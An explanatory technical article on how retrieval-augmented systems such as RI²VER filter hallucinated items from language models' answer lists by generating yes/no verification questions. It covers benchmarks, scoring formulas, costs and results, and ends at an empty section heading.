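# Filtering wrong answers from language-model lists with generated yes/no verification questions

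## What is a multi-answer question, and why do language models answer it badly?

A multi-answer question is one whose correct answer is a set of items, such as all the films by one director or all the plants native to one country. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to answer these questions with lists that include wrong items and omit some right ones. One remedy for the wrong items is to filter the list. A model turns the question into short true-or-false checks, uses text from a reference collection to test every item against them, and drops the items that fail.

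In *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a system that filters its answers with verification questions, "What work did Mel Brooks both write for and direct?" Counting only feature films, the full answer has eleven items, because Brooks directed eleven and wrote or co-wrote all of them. Suppose a model returns ten titles. Six are right: *The Producers*, *Blazing Saddles*, *Young Frankenstein*, *Silent Movie*, *Spaceballs* and *Robin Hood: Men in Tights*. The other four are wrong. Brooks wrote for *New Faces* but did not direct it. He produced *The Elephant Man*, which David Lynch directed, and *To Be or Not to Be*, which Alan Johnson directed. *The Duchess and the Dirtwater Fox* is a Melvin Frank film. This list is invented, but Chen and colleagues did find *The Duchess and the Dirtwater Fox* among their system's answers after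 filtering. Researchers call such an error a hallucination, meaning something a model presents as fact that is neither true nor supported by the text it was given.

Three scores describe a list like this. Precision is the share of returned answers that are correct, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Recall is the share of all correct answers that the list returns, here 6 out of 11, or 54.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

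$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.600 \times 0.545}{0.600 + 0.545} \approx 0.571$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so listing every film ever made (perfect recall, hardly any precision) or naming one safe title gives a low F1. A perfect filter would delete the four wrong titles, raising precision to 100% and F1 to 70.6%. If it also deleted *Spaceballs* by mistake, F1 would fall to 62.5%. No filter can add the five films that the model never mentioned, so the final score depends heavily on how the model generates the list.

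The simplest way to get a list is to have the model answer from what it learned in training, which is called closed-book answering. When Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, on one of the test collections described below, it did poorly, with a precision of 34.0% and a recall of 23.7%. Models are weakest on obscure people and works, and long lists include many of them.

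The usual fix is retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever searches a text collection for passages relevant to the query, and a model called the reader proposes answers from them. This works well when a few documents hold the answer, but it struggles when the information is spread across many, as Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) point out in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*. "Who played midfielder for Argentina?" has 98 correct answers, probably scattered over dozens of passages. The retriever has to find those passages, and the reader has to process them all without missing names or inventing any.

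### The test collections

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of questions with answer keys: QAMPARI (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022), RoMQA (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2022), and QUEST (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023).

| Collection | How conditions combine | Answers per question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | one condition, two with "and", or a chain of two | at least 5; mean 13, median 7 | What movies were produced and directed by Clint Eastwood? |
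| RoMQA | "and", sometimes "not" | mean 108.6, median 11 | Who was a pianist born in Paris? |
| QUEST | "and", "or", "not" | at most 20; mean 10.5 | Trees of Manitoba or Subarctic America |

QAMPARI draws on Wikipedia tables and on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between two entities (Barack Obama, received award, Nobel Peace Prize). A simple question, such as "Who was drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?", follows one link. An intersection question, like the one about Eastwood, asks for items that satisfy two links. A composition question follows one link and then another. For example, to name the directors of films with Stephen King as screenwriter, a system must first find the films. Of the 1,000 test questions, 500 are simple, 200 are intersections and 300 are compositions. Each answer to an intersection or composition question typically needs two passages to support it.

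RoMQA also comes from Wikidata, but its questions have more conditions and its answer sets can exceed a thousand answers, which explains the gap between mean and median. Most questions have two positive conditions and at most one negative condition. Zhong and colleagues grouped related questions, so "Who was a pianist born in Paris?" is in the same group as a question about classical pianists *not* born in Paris. The negative version is awkward to research because the obvious method is to subtract one very large set of people from another.

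One experiment by Zhong and colleagues separates finding evidence from judging it. They gave models 100 candidate answers per question, meaning items that a system has proposed but not yet checked, and asked which were correct. OPT-175B, a large open model of the time, reached an F1 of 38.5% after seeing eight examples. Accepting every candidate would have scored 33.5%. A much smaller model that they had trained for the task reached 63.8% with retrieved text, and 95.0% when given the sentences known to support each condition. They note that the 95.0% overstates the model's ability, because supplying those sentences does part of the reasoning for it. Still, the gap between 63.8% and 95.0% suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the right sentences.

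QUEST has 3,357 queries about films, books, plants and animals. Its makers took Wikipedia category names, combined up to three of them, and had paid workers rephrase the result as something a person might type. A system must then pick the matching entries out of 325,505. The best system that Malaviya and colleagues tested, a retriever followed by a model that judged each document against the whole query, had an average precision of 16.5%, recall of 36.8% and F1 of 19.2%. (The harmonic mean of those two averages would be 22.8%. The difference arises because researchers compute F1 for each question and then average, and the same holds for nearly every F1 quoted from here on.)

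That system had an F1 of 28.2% on queries joining two categories with "or" but only 9.2% on those joining two with "and", although Malaviya and colleagues caution that the query types also differ in other ways. In 83% of the cases they examined where the judging model wrongly accepted an item for a two-category "and" query, the item met one condition and failed the other. *New Faces* in the Brooks list is this kind of error.

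None of the answer keys is complete, so some answers marked wrong are correct. Amouyal and colleagues spent up to twelve minutes per question looking for missing answers to 200 QAMPARI questions. They found some for 70% of the questions, and measured precision rose by about five points, but the ranking of the systems did not change. On QUEST, Malaviya and colleagues judged 28.8% of a sample of answers marked false to be correct. Scales and colleagues rechecked the key for a 100-question subset by hand and concluded that the key was wrong or debatable for a third or more of the errors in an earlier study. Absolute precision figures are therefore too low, probably by a good deal, and comparisons between systems on the same key are safer.

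Researchers still use these collections, which are a few years old, and build new ones like them. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) uses an enlarged version of QUEST with 11,854 queries. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) tests web-browsing agents on 900 prompts that require complete answer sets, and it scores only the final set. The agent must also decide for itself when it has searched enough, a difficulty that *FALCA* (2026) describes.

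### Reading passages together or one at a time

After the retriever returns, say, 200 passages, the reader can process them in two ways. In joint reading, it gets all the passages at once and writes one list. In independent reading, it gets one passage at a time and proposes any answers that passage seems to contain, and the system pools the answers.

Chen and colleagues compared the two on QAMPARI with the same 200 passages and two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The scores are percentages.

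| Reader | Way of reading | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | joint | 26.6 | 37.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | independent | 10.2 | 69.5 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | joint | 32.8 | 37.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | independent | 27.8 | 66.5 | 35.4 |

Reading each passage independently finds far more of the correct answers. It finds nearly all of those in the 200 passages, which contained only 72.5% of the full set. A short passage leaves the reader little to overlook, and listing one answer doesn't leave less room for others.

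The drawback is that the reader model gets 200 separate chances to make up an answer. Many retrieved passages are irrelevant to the question, but a model told to look for answers will often produce one anyway. When asked which film Paul Heller produced, the smaller Llama read a passage about an early film producer called Robert W. Paul and answered *A Railway Collision*. When asked for a Tamil film starring Kamal Haasan, it answered *Aruthu*, which the passage describes as a Malayalam-language film with Haasan in it. The larger model was much less prone to this error and lost five points of precision, compared with sixteen for the smaller one.

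An earlier experiment by Amouyal and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained one reader that takes passages one at a time and another that takes them together, and in one test gave both only passages known to contain evidence. The independent reader had 71.5% recall and the joint reader 47.5%, with almost the same precision (60.9% and 62.7%). So reading one passage at a time does not seem to reduce precision much by itself. Irrelevant passages reduce it, and outside a test like this one nobody can remove them all beforehand.

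For the smaller Llama, independent reading on its own lowers F1 from 28.1% to 16.3%. It helps only if a later step can tell correct candidates from wrong ones.

### Gathering first, checking afterwards

Shao and Huang (2021), in *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework*, argued for separating the search for candidate answers from their verification, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. They worked mainly with AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with about two answers each. A typical question is "When did *You Don't Know Jack* come out?", which could refer to a 1995 video game, a 2012 Facebook game or a 2010 television film.

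The best systems at the time retrieved about a hundred passages, used a second model (a reranker) to choose the best ten, and had a large reader model process those ten together. Ten was roughly the most the hardware could hold. Shao and Huang rebuilt such a system but replaced its reranker with one that had information about which passages contained a correct answer. Even with this unfair advantage, the reader produced only 1,554 of the 3,670 correct answers in the chosen passages. Shao and Huang traced the missed answers to three problems.

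1. The reranker must decide how to divide ten places among the answers without knowing how many passages the reader needs before it will accept each one. Some answers get redundant passages that could have made room for others.
2. Evidence goes to waste. Answers that the reader missed had 3.13 supporting passages among the ten on average, against 5.08 for answers it found. More support for the missed answers was available among the hundred, but the reranker had cut it.
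3. Answers interfere with one another. Whether the reader reports one correct answer depends partly on the evidence for a different one.

Shao and Huang tested the third claim directly. They picked 179 questions where the reader had found one correct answer but missed another, despite being given evidence for both. They replaced passages supporting the answer it had found with the same number of passages containing no correct answer, and left the evidence for all other answers unchanged. For 43.6% of the questions, the reader then gave at least one answer it had previously missed.

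In 40.0% of the successful cases, the recovered answer's passages had scored as *more* relevant than the ones removed. This fits badly with the idea that the reader was simply ranking the answers and reporting the likeliest. Shao and Huang could try different subsets of passages and counted a success if any removal worked, so the 43.6% shows how often the reader *can* be made to recover an answer. Some of that may be instability under any change of input.

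Their own system has three parts. A "recaller" reads each of the hundred passages independently and proposes candidates, on average 28.7 per question. An "evidence aggregator" then picks ten passages for each candidate, putting those that mention the candidate first and ordering them by closeness to the question and candidate taken together. Finally a verifier, a model with three billion parameters, reads the question, the candidate and its ten passages, and produces the word "right" or "wrong". If $r$ and $w$ are the raw scores that the model assigns to the two words, the candidate's validity score is

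$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{w}}$$

and the system keeps the candidate if this exceeds a threshold (0.5 for AmbigQA). Shao and Huang trained the verifier for the job, on ten invalid candidates for every valid one.

On AmbigQA's development questions, the recaller alone had a recall of 72.6% and a precision of 6.3%. Verification raised precision to 57.7% and lowered recall to 55.2%, which increased F1 from 10.9% to 52.1%. The system returned 31.7% more correct answers than the one with the all-seeing reranker. Its F1 on the test questions was 46.2%, against 43.5% for the best earlier system. On WebQSP, a second collection, its F1 was 55.8%, against 53.1%. The interference also mostly went away. When Shao and Huang removed other answers' passages from a candidate's evidence, only 3.4% of the correct answers that the verifier had accepted dropped below the threshold.

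The full system was slower than the earlier one, taking 9.73 seconds per question compared with an estimated 1.51. A slimmed-down version took 1.88 seconds and kept most of the gain.

The verifier also rejected 1,242 of the 3,288 correct candidates that reached it. In a sample of 25 of these rejected candidates, 76% had straightforward evidence among their ten passages. Shao and Huang suspect that the training data caused these errors, since an incomplete answer key teaches a model to reject some correct answers. The key's gaps also affected scoring. Of 25 accepted answers that the key marked wrong, 20 were correct, but the key had either worded them differently or missed them. These samples are small, but the results are consistent with the rechecks of QAMPARI and QUEST.

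Shao and Huang's verifier judged each candidate against the whole question in a single step, without generating smaller questions. For *You Don't Know Jack*, there is hardly anything to split. The Brooks question has two conditions, and a whole-question verifier shown *New Faces* would give a single verdict on both. A passage crediting Brooks as a writer would pull that verdict towards "right", and the verifier would not have to check separately who directed. The search for evidence has the same limitation, because it uses one query for the question and candidate together. Chen and colleagues criticise the earlier system for handling only ambiguous questions and for checking all the conditions at once. Their own filter generates a separate verification question for each condition.

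## How does the filter work, step by step?

Chen and colleagues call their system RI²VER, short for "retrieval-augmented independent reading with inter-passage verification". After independent reading, a verifier answers a few true-or-false questions about each candidate. The main version uses only off-the-shelf models, whereas Shao and Huang trained their verifier for the task. The reader is either of the two Llama models compared earlier. The smaller one always writes and answers the verification questions, even when the larger one is the reader.

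Their running example is "Who were employed by the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School?" Curtis is a conservatory in Philadelphia and Juilliard is one in New York, and a correct answer must have worked at both. Four candidates are worth following through the system:

- Michael Tree, a violist, taught at both schools, and a single passage is enough to show it.
- Renée Longy, a pianist and music theorist, also taught at both, but the passage that produced her name places her only at Juilliard.
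- David Effron, a conductor, taught at Curtis from 1970 to 1977 and then moved to the Eastman School of Music and Indiana University.
- Field Concert Hall is a building.

### Collecting the candidates

The text collection is a copy of Wikipedia from August 2021, which Chen and colleagues cut into 100-word passages. RI²VER keeps the 1,000 passages that best match the question. *RVR* (Qian, Chen and Choi, 2026), which used a copy from the same date, reports 25.9 million passages in total.

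For QAMPARI, it ranks the passages in two ways. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. NV-Embed-v2, a neural model, turns a text into a list of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a passage about someone "on the faculty" can match a question about who was "employed". A method called reciprocal rank fusion merges the two rankings by giving each passage $p$ the score

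$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{c + r_1(p)} + \frac{1}{c + r_2(p)}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are its positions in the two rankings and $c$ is a constant, usually 60. A passage in 5th and 20th place scores 0.028, while one in 1st and 400th place scores 0.019, so the method favours passages that both rankings place fairly high. On RoMQA, BM25 did so much worse than NV-Embed-v2 that merging made the results worse, and Chen and colleagues used the neural model alone.

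The reader then goes through the top 200 passages one at a time. It is prompted to answer only from the passage, list any answers as bullet points, and reply "There is no answer" if the passage is irrelevant. In the example, a passage listing Michael Tree's teaching posts yields his name. Another passage describes Longy and the violinist Ivan Galamian as colleagues at Juilliard, and yields both names. A third is about Curtis High School, a public school in New York City, and should yield nothing. The system pools all the names and records which passage each came from.

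The reader will propose Longy only if it accepts partial support, because her passage doesn't connect her with Curtis. Chen and colleagues write that they instruct the reader to propose answers that a passage supports "fully or partially", but the prompt they print doesn't mention partial support. It instructs the reader to give "all the correct answers", which would exclude Longy if taken literally. For questions with two conditions, the high recall of independent reading therefore relies partly on the reader proposing partially supported answers without being told to in the printed prompt. A different model with the same prompt might be stricter and find fewer correct answers.

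### Writing the checks once

Next, the 8-billion-parameter Llama turns the original question into verification questions. It sees a few worked examples first, and writes down a short line of reasoning before the questions themselves. For the conservatory question, it produces one category question and two factual questions:

1. Is "[answer]" a person's name?
2. Was "[answer]" employed at Curtis Institute of Music?
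3. Was "[answer]" employed at the Juilliard School?

The slot marked "[answer]" stays empty at this point. Later, ordinary text substitution fills in each candidate's name, so the system needs only one model call to write the questions, however many candidates there are. The same questions are used to check every candidate, so one badly written question affects the whole list. If the model had written "Did [answer] study at the Juilliard School?", the filter would drop every teacher who had not also been a student there. The prompt therefore includes rules about what the questions may ask. A later section covers these rules.

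### Which passages each check sees

The category question comes with only the passage that produced the candidate. This is normally enough, since a passage that mentions Field Concert Hall usually makes clear that it is a hall.

A factual question comes with that same passage and one more. To find the extra passage, the system puts the candidate's name into the question and searches for the result. For Longy, the extra passage matters little in the second factual check, because her original passage already places her at Juilliard. It matters more in the first, where the system searches for "Was Renée Longy employed at Curtis Institute of Music?" This query is much more specific than the original question and may bring up a passage about her career that ranked too low for the reader to see.

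This second search covers only the 1,000 passages from the first retrieval. It takes very little compute, because the system has already computed the number lists for those passages. It only has to compute one for the new query and compare it with 1,000 others instead of all 25.9 million from Wikipedia. The search also makes use of the 800 passages that the reader never received. But if no passage about Longy's time at Curtis was among the original 1,000, the second search can't find one, however good the query is. Chen and colleagues report that the 1,000 passages found by the merged retriever contain the names of up to 81.2% of QAMPARI's correct answers. The share that the filter could fully confirm is probably lower, because that requires evidence for every condition.

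The passages matter because models are much worse at judging facts from memory. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) had models judge statements with and without ten retrieved passages. FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, correctly judged 93.8% of the statements in one Wikipedia-based collection with passages and 74.4% without them. In a second collection, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 56.0% without passages. Of the four models tested at writing statements, FLAN-T5 was the least factual, yet it matched or beat GPT-3.5 at checking them. Chen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fairly small models can be good verifiers.

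### From two probabilities to a verdict

The verifier's prompt contains the passages, one filled-in question and some instructions. The verifier may answer only "True" or "False", without an explanation. It should answer "True" if the text contains sufficient evidence. For all other cases, the instruction is "If the document provided is irrelevant or insufficient, then answer 'False'."

"False" therefore means that the passages either contradict the claim or do not settle it. The example needs this rule because an encyclopedia rarely lists the places where someone did not work. No passage is likely to state that David Effron never taught at Juilliard. The filter rejects him because it finds no evidence that he did. It also rejects correct candidates when evidence for them is missing, which is the main way it loses correct answers.

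The prompt ends with the word "Answer:", so the next word should be the verdict. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). RI²VER doesn't wait for the model to write anything. It reads off the probability of "True", $p^{+}$, and the probability of "False", $p^{-}$, and takes whichever is larger. If a question has one category check and $L$ factual checks, then

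$$\text{keep the candidate} \iff p^{+}_{0} > p^{-}_{0} \;\text{ and }\; p^{+}_{l} > p^{-}_{l} \;\text{ for every } l = 1, \dots, L$$

where check 0 is the category check. Questions with "not" in them need an adjustment, since for those a negation tag reverses what counts as a pass.

One complication is that a model may split its probability between "True" and variants such as "true". Chen and colleagues follow the method of Guan and colleagues, who add up the probabilities of all the accepted forms of each verdict and then rescale:

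$$s = \frac{\sum_{w \in T} P(w)}{\sum_{w \in T} P(w) + \sum_{w \in F} P(w)}$$

Here $T$ is the set of accepted positive words and $F$ the set of negative ones. Guan and colleagues accepted "Yes", "yes" and "YES", along with the letter "A" for the first of two options. Suppose the verifier assigns probability 0.44 to "True", 0.08 to "true", 0.43 to "False" and 0.05 to everything else. Then $s = 0.52 / 0.95 \approx 0.55$, which is above one half, so the check passes. Without the second spelling, "True" would have led "False" by only 0.01.

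RI²VER's rule fixes the cut-off for passing a check at one half. This avoids tuning the cut-off on examples but discards how sure the verifier was, so a check that passes at 0.55 counts as much as one that passes at 0.99. The score has the same form as Shao and Huang's validity score, but they treated the cut-off as a setting, which lets a user trade recall for precision.

The following table shows the result of each check for the four candidates. Chen and colleagues give the outcomes for Tree and Effron and use Field Concert Hall as their example of a wrong category. The passages in quotation marks are invented for illustration, and Longy's result assumes that the second search finds a passage like the one shown.

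| Candidate | Passage it came from | Person's name? | Employed at Curtis? | Employed at Juilliard? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Tree | A list of his teaching posts, including both schools | True | True | True | Keep |
| Renée Longy | Longy and Galamian as colleagues at Juilliard | True | True, from the extra passage: "Longy also taught theory at Curtis" | True | Keep |
| David Effron | "Effron taught at Curtis until 1977" | True | True | False; the extra passage is about someone else: "The conductor led Juilliard's orchestra for a decade" | Drop |
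| Field Concert Hall | "Curtis students perform in Field Concert Hall" | False | Not asked | Not asked | Drop |

The search always returns the best match among the 1,000 passages, even if that match is poor. Effron's extra passage, for example, is about another conductor at Juilliard and shares several words with the query. A verifier could mistakenly attribute the Juilliard job to Effron. The instruction about irrelevant evidence is meant to prevent this, but the rule doesn't enforce it.

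Requiring every check to pass makes the filter strict. Suppose the verifier answers each question about a correct candidate correctly 95% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent. A correct candidate facing three checks survives with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$, so the filter loses about one correct answer in seven. With four checks it loses nearly one in five. A wrong candidate that fails only one condition, like Effron, gets through if the verifier makes a mistake on that question, while a candidate that fails two conditions gets through only if it makes two. The mistakes are probably not independent, because all the checks on a candidate share its original passage, and a misleading passage could cause errors on several of them at once.

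### The whole procedure

In pseudocode, for a question without negation:

```
pool = retrieve(question, 1000)
candidates = []
for passage in first 200 of pool:
    for name in read(question, passage):
        add (name, passage) to candidates

category, facts = write_checks(question)   # one call

kept = {}
for (name, source) in candidates:
    if not verify(fill(category, name), [source]):
        continue                           # no second search
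    results = []
    for fact in facts:
        check = fill(fact, name)
        extra = search(pool, check, 1)
        add verify(check, [source, extra]) to results
    if all results are True:
        add name to kept
return kept

verify(check, passages):
    return P("True") > P("False")
```

Chen and colleagues do not say which passage counts as a name's source when several passages yield the same name, so the pseudocode's handling of this case is a guess. It tests each pairing of name and passage separately and keeps the name if any pairing passes. Merging duplicates first would take fewer calls but give a correct answer fewer chances to pass. For example, if Tree's name had come up in both a list of his posts and a concert review, merging could leave only the review as his source.

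The system runs the category check first to save work, because that check uses a passage it already has, while each factual check needs a new search. The order can't affect which candidates survive, since a candidate has to pass every check. When Field Concert Hall fails the category check, the system skips two searches and two more verifier calls. It could save more by also stopping at the first failed factual check, but Chen and colleagues mention only the shortcut after the category check.

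### What the filter costs

Chen and colleagues measured the average time per QAMPARI question with the 8-billion-parameter Llama on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

| Method | Seconds per question |
|---|---|
| Independent reading | 6.80 |
| Joint reading | 9.39 |
| RI²VER (independent reading plus the filter) | 32.90 |

The filter adds 26.1 seconds per question, about four fifths of the total time, so the 1,000 questions in the QAMPARI test set take roughly nine hours instead of two. Independent reading is faster than joint reading even though it makes 200 calls instead of one, probably because a model does more work per word on longer texts and a graphics processor can handle many short texts at once.

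Most of the added time comes from running the verifier. Chen and colleagues give the number of calls as the number of candidates times the number of factual questions. The category checks add one more call per candidate, so with $C$ candidates, of which $C'$ pass the category check, and $L$ factual questions, the total is

$$C + C' \times L$$

They do not report $C$, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. With a recall of 69.5%, the smaller Llama finds about 9 of the 13 correct answers to an average QAMPARI question. With a precision of 10.2%, that implies about 90 candidates per question. Averages over questions don't combine exactly like this, so the true number could be quite different. With two factual questions, 90 candidates need at most 270 verifier calls, on top of 200 calls for reading and one for writing the questions. The same calculation for the 70-billion-parameter reader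 gives about 30 candidates and at most 90 verifier calls. A more precise reader therefore reduces the compute needed for filtering, although each of its own 200 calls takes more compute.

Each verifier call is short. A language model processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefilling, and then needs another pass for each token after the first, so a one-word verdict needs only the prefilling pass. *PrefillOnly* (2025) treats such requests as a separate kind of workload that software can serve faster than ordinary text generation. Its example, which has the same form as RI²VER's checks, is a recommendation system that sends fifty requests, one per document, restricts the output to "Yes" or "No", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the document's score.

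Results from newer equipment suggest that much of the 26 seconds is avoidable. Qian and colleagues, who also work on QAMPARI, have a model judge whether each of 100 retrieved passages is relevant, yes or no. This takes about one second per question on Nvidia's newer H200 processors, or about a hundredth of a second per check, against perhaps a tenth for RI²VER by the rough count above. The comparison covers only speed, because their system checks passages rather than candidate answers. It also uses a different verifier, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters that activates only about 3 billion of them at a time. In the same tests, a search agent called Tongyi DeepResearch, which decides for itself what to look up next, took between 190 and 345 seconds per question, much longer than the original RI²VER.

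Chen and colleagues suggest speeding up both halves of the filter. The second search requires very little arithmetic because it compares one or two short queries per candidate with 1,000 stored passages. Turning each query into numbers takes longer because NV-Embed-v2 is built on a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers propose using a smaller embedding model, using shorter lists of numbers, or storing the numbers at lower precision.

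The RI²VER paper regards the verifier as the main bottleneck and proposes using a small model trained only to check facts. It cites *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), whose checker has 770 million parameters, less than a tenth of the size of RI²VER's verifier. On a collection of human-labelled claims, that checker was about as accurate as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. *MiniCheck* also had to handle a large number of checks, since checking each fact in one biography of 110 to 150 words against five documents takes 130 to 205 separate checks.

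*MiniCheck* would need some adapting. It takes a document and a statement, so "Was David Effron employed at the Juilliard School?" would have to become "David Effron was employed at the Juilliard School." It also normally checks a statement against one document at a time and accepts it if any document supports it, while RI²VER's verifier reads two passages together. This difference matters little for a simple fact about employment, but more for a question like "Is there a movie that is directed by [answer] and written by Christina Hodson?", where one passage may name the director and another the writer. Tang and colleagues note that joining the documents would handle such cases, though they did not need to do so for their own data.

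It is less clear how small a verifier can be if it gives only a one-word verdict. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict. On Tang and colleagues' benchmark, it reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, slightly ahead of a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck at 77.4%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%.) The same model scored 57.5% when trained to give only the verdict. Writing an explanation first is slower than a single pass, and with hundreds of checks per question, the extra time could cancel out much of the benefit of a small model.

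The explanation may not account for the whole gap. MiniCheck is even smaller, at 770 million parameters, and gives a verdict without explaining it, yet it did well. On a second test, of scientific claims, the verdict-only model scored 21.7%. A model that only lacked the ability to reason should score near 50%, the rate for guessing, so something else probably went wrong in its training or in how it formatted its answers.

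## How much does the filter reduce errors?

On QAMPARI, the filter more than doubles the smaller Llama's F1. By a rough estimate, it removes nearly four in five wrong candidates and about one in seven right ones. It helps the larger Llama much less, because that model's unfiltered list has fewer errors.

### Scores before and after filtering

Chen and colleagues ran RI²VER on the 1,000 test questions of QAMPARI and on 7,000 development questions from RoMQA. On QAMPARI they also tried a third reader, a version of Google's older and much smaller T5 model that Amouyal and colleagues had trained on that collection. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama checked the candidates from all three readers. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an answer in the key or one of the alternative names listed there.

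In the table, each cell gives the score for independent reading alone and then the score after filtering, in percent.

| Collection | Reader | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | T5 | 12.94 → 26.14 | 32.50 → 28.75 | 16.72 → 24.89 | 8.17 |
| QAMPARI | Llama 8B | 10.24 → 31.41 | 69.54 → 60.17 | 16.28 → 36.33 | 20.05 |
| QAMPARI | Llama 70B | 27.80 → 37.23 | 66.46 → 58.91 | 35.42 → 40.70 | 5.28 |
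| RoMQA | Llama 8B | 6.54 → 15.43 | 44.19 → 32.08 | 8.39 → 15.83 | 7.44 |
| RoMQA | Llama 70B | 12.90 → 19.55 | 40.17 → 31.53 | 14.40 → 19.24 | 4.84 |

Recall falls in every row, but precision rises by enough to outweigh the loss.

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report an average F1 improvement of 11.17 points and mention both collections, but the five gains in the table average 9.16. The higher figure is the mean of the three QAMPARI gains, and most of it comes from the 20-point gain for the smaller Llama. That gain is measured against unfiltered independent reading and would be smaller against joint reading, which does better for this model.

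A better test is to compare the whole system with the other ways of answering the same questions.

| Method | Model | QAMPARI F1 | RoMQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Llama 70B | 21.3 | 10.3 |
| Closed-book | GPT-4o | 24.6 | 12.2 |
| Llatrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 20.3 | 15.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | T5 | 30.2 | not tested |
| Joint reading | Llama 8B | 28.1 | 10.7 |
| Joint reading | Llama 70B | 33.6 | 12.2 |
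| RI²VER | T5 | 24.9 | not tested |
| RI²VER | Llama 8B | 36.3 | 15.8 |
| RI²VER | Llama 70B | 40.7 | 19.2 |

Llatrieval is a 2024 system in which a model checks the retrieved passages and rewrites the search query to find better ones. Fusion-in-Decoder is a form of joint reading that encodes each passage separately and then writes one list from all of them.

With the smaller Llama model, RI²VER scores 8.2 points higher than joint reading by the same model on QAMPARI and 5.1 points higher on RoMQA. With the larger model, the differences are 7.1 and 7.0 points. The advantage over joint reading is therefore about the same for both sizes, even though their gains from before to after filtering are very different. With T5, RI²VER scores more than five points below Fusion-in-Decoder because T5 found only 32.5% of the correct answers when it read passages one at a time.

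The smaller Llama with the filter also slightly outscores the larger Llama without it, at 36.3% against 35.4% for independent reading. On RoMQA, the smaller Llama leads Llatrieval by only 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues give no error margins for these scores.

The scores may vary between runs. A separate experiment tested how many extra passages to fetch per check. With the standard setting of one passage, F1 on QAMPARI was 32.3%, four points below the main result. On RoMQA, recall after filtering was 45.3% in that experiment, higher than the 44.2% before filtering in the main table. A filter can't add answers, so the two experiments must have used different questions or different candidates. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

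On QAMPARI, the smaller Llama's filtered F1 was 53.9% on intersection questions and 42.0% on composition questions, but only 25.1% on simple questions. The low score is surprising because simple questions have just one condition. One possible reason is that a wrong candidate then has to pass only one factual check. Simple questions also have about 20 correct answers on average, twice as many as the other types.

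The filter also makes it practical to read more passages. Most passages further down the ranking are irrelevant, and as the smaller Llama reads them, its precision drops steeply without the filter but much more gradually with it. Chen and colleagues report that the larger Llama's precision with the filter stays at around 36–38% even after it has read all 1,000 passages. Recall keeps rising as the model reads more, so the 40.7% in the table is probably not the best this system could do, although reading 1,000 passages takes five times as many reader calls.

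### What share of the wrong answers goes

Precision after filtering depends partly on the filter and partly on how many wrong answers there were at the start. To separate the two, suppose a list has $R$ right candidates and $W$ wrong ones, and the filter keeps a share $a$ of the right ones and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The odds that a returned answer is right are $R/W$ before filtering and $aR/bW$ afterwards. In terms of precision, with $P$ for the value before and $P'$ for the value after,

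$$\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{P}{1-P}$$

So the filter multiplies the odds by $a/b$. A filter that deleted candidates at random would have $a = b$ and leave precision unchanged. The filter multiplies recall by $a$.

Both shares can therefore be estimated from the published scores. For the smaller Llama on QAMPARI, $a = 60.17/69.54 \approx 0.87$. The odds go from $0.1024/0.8976 \approx 0.114$ to $0.3141/0.6859 \approx 0.458$, a factor of 4.0, which gives $b \approx 0.22$. The same calculation for every row gives:

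| Collection | Reader | Right candidates kept | Wrong candidates kept | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | T5 | 88% | 37% | 2.4 |
| QAMPARI | Llama 8B | 87% | 22% | 4.0 |
| QAMPARI | Llama 70B | 89% | 58% | 1.5 |
| RoMQA | Llama 8B | 73% | 28% | 2.6 |
| RoMQA | Llama 70B | 78% | 48% | 1.6 |

These are rough estimates, because the formula is exact only for a single list and the published scores are averages over questions.

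The same quantities show when filtering is worth doing at all. If the key has $N$ correct answers, F1 for one question is $2R/(R+W+N)$ before filtering and $2aR/(aR+bW+N)$ afterwards. The second is larger exactly when

$$(a-b)\,W > (1-a)\,N$$

Only the left side grows with the number of wrong candidates, so the same filter can improve a list with many wrong candidates and harm a list with few. In the Mel Brooks example, F1 rose even when the filter deleted *Spaceballs* along with all four wrong titles. If it had deleted *Spaceballs* and only two of the wrong titles, F1 would have fallen from 57.1% to 55.6%.

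For a QAMPARI question with 13 correct answers, the estimated shares imply that filtering is worthwhile once the smaller Llama's list has about three wrong candidates or the larger Llama's list has about five, and both lists have far more.

### Why the larger reader's errors are harder to remove

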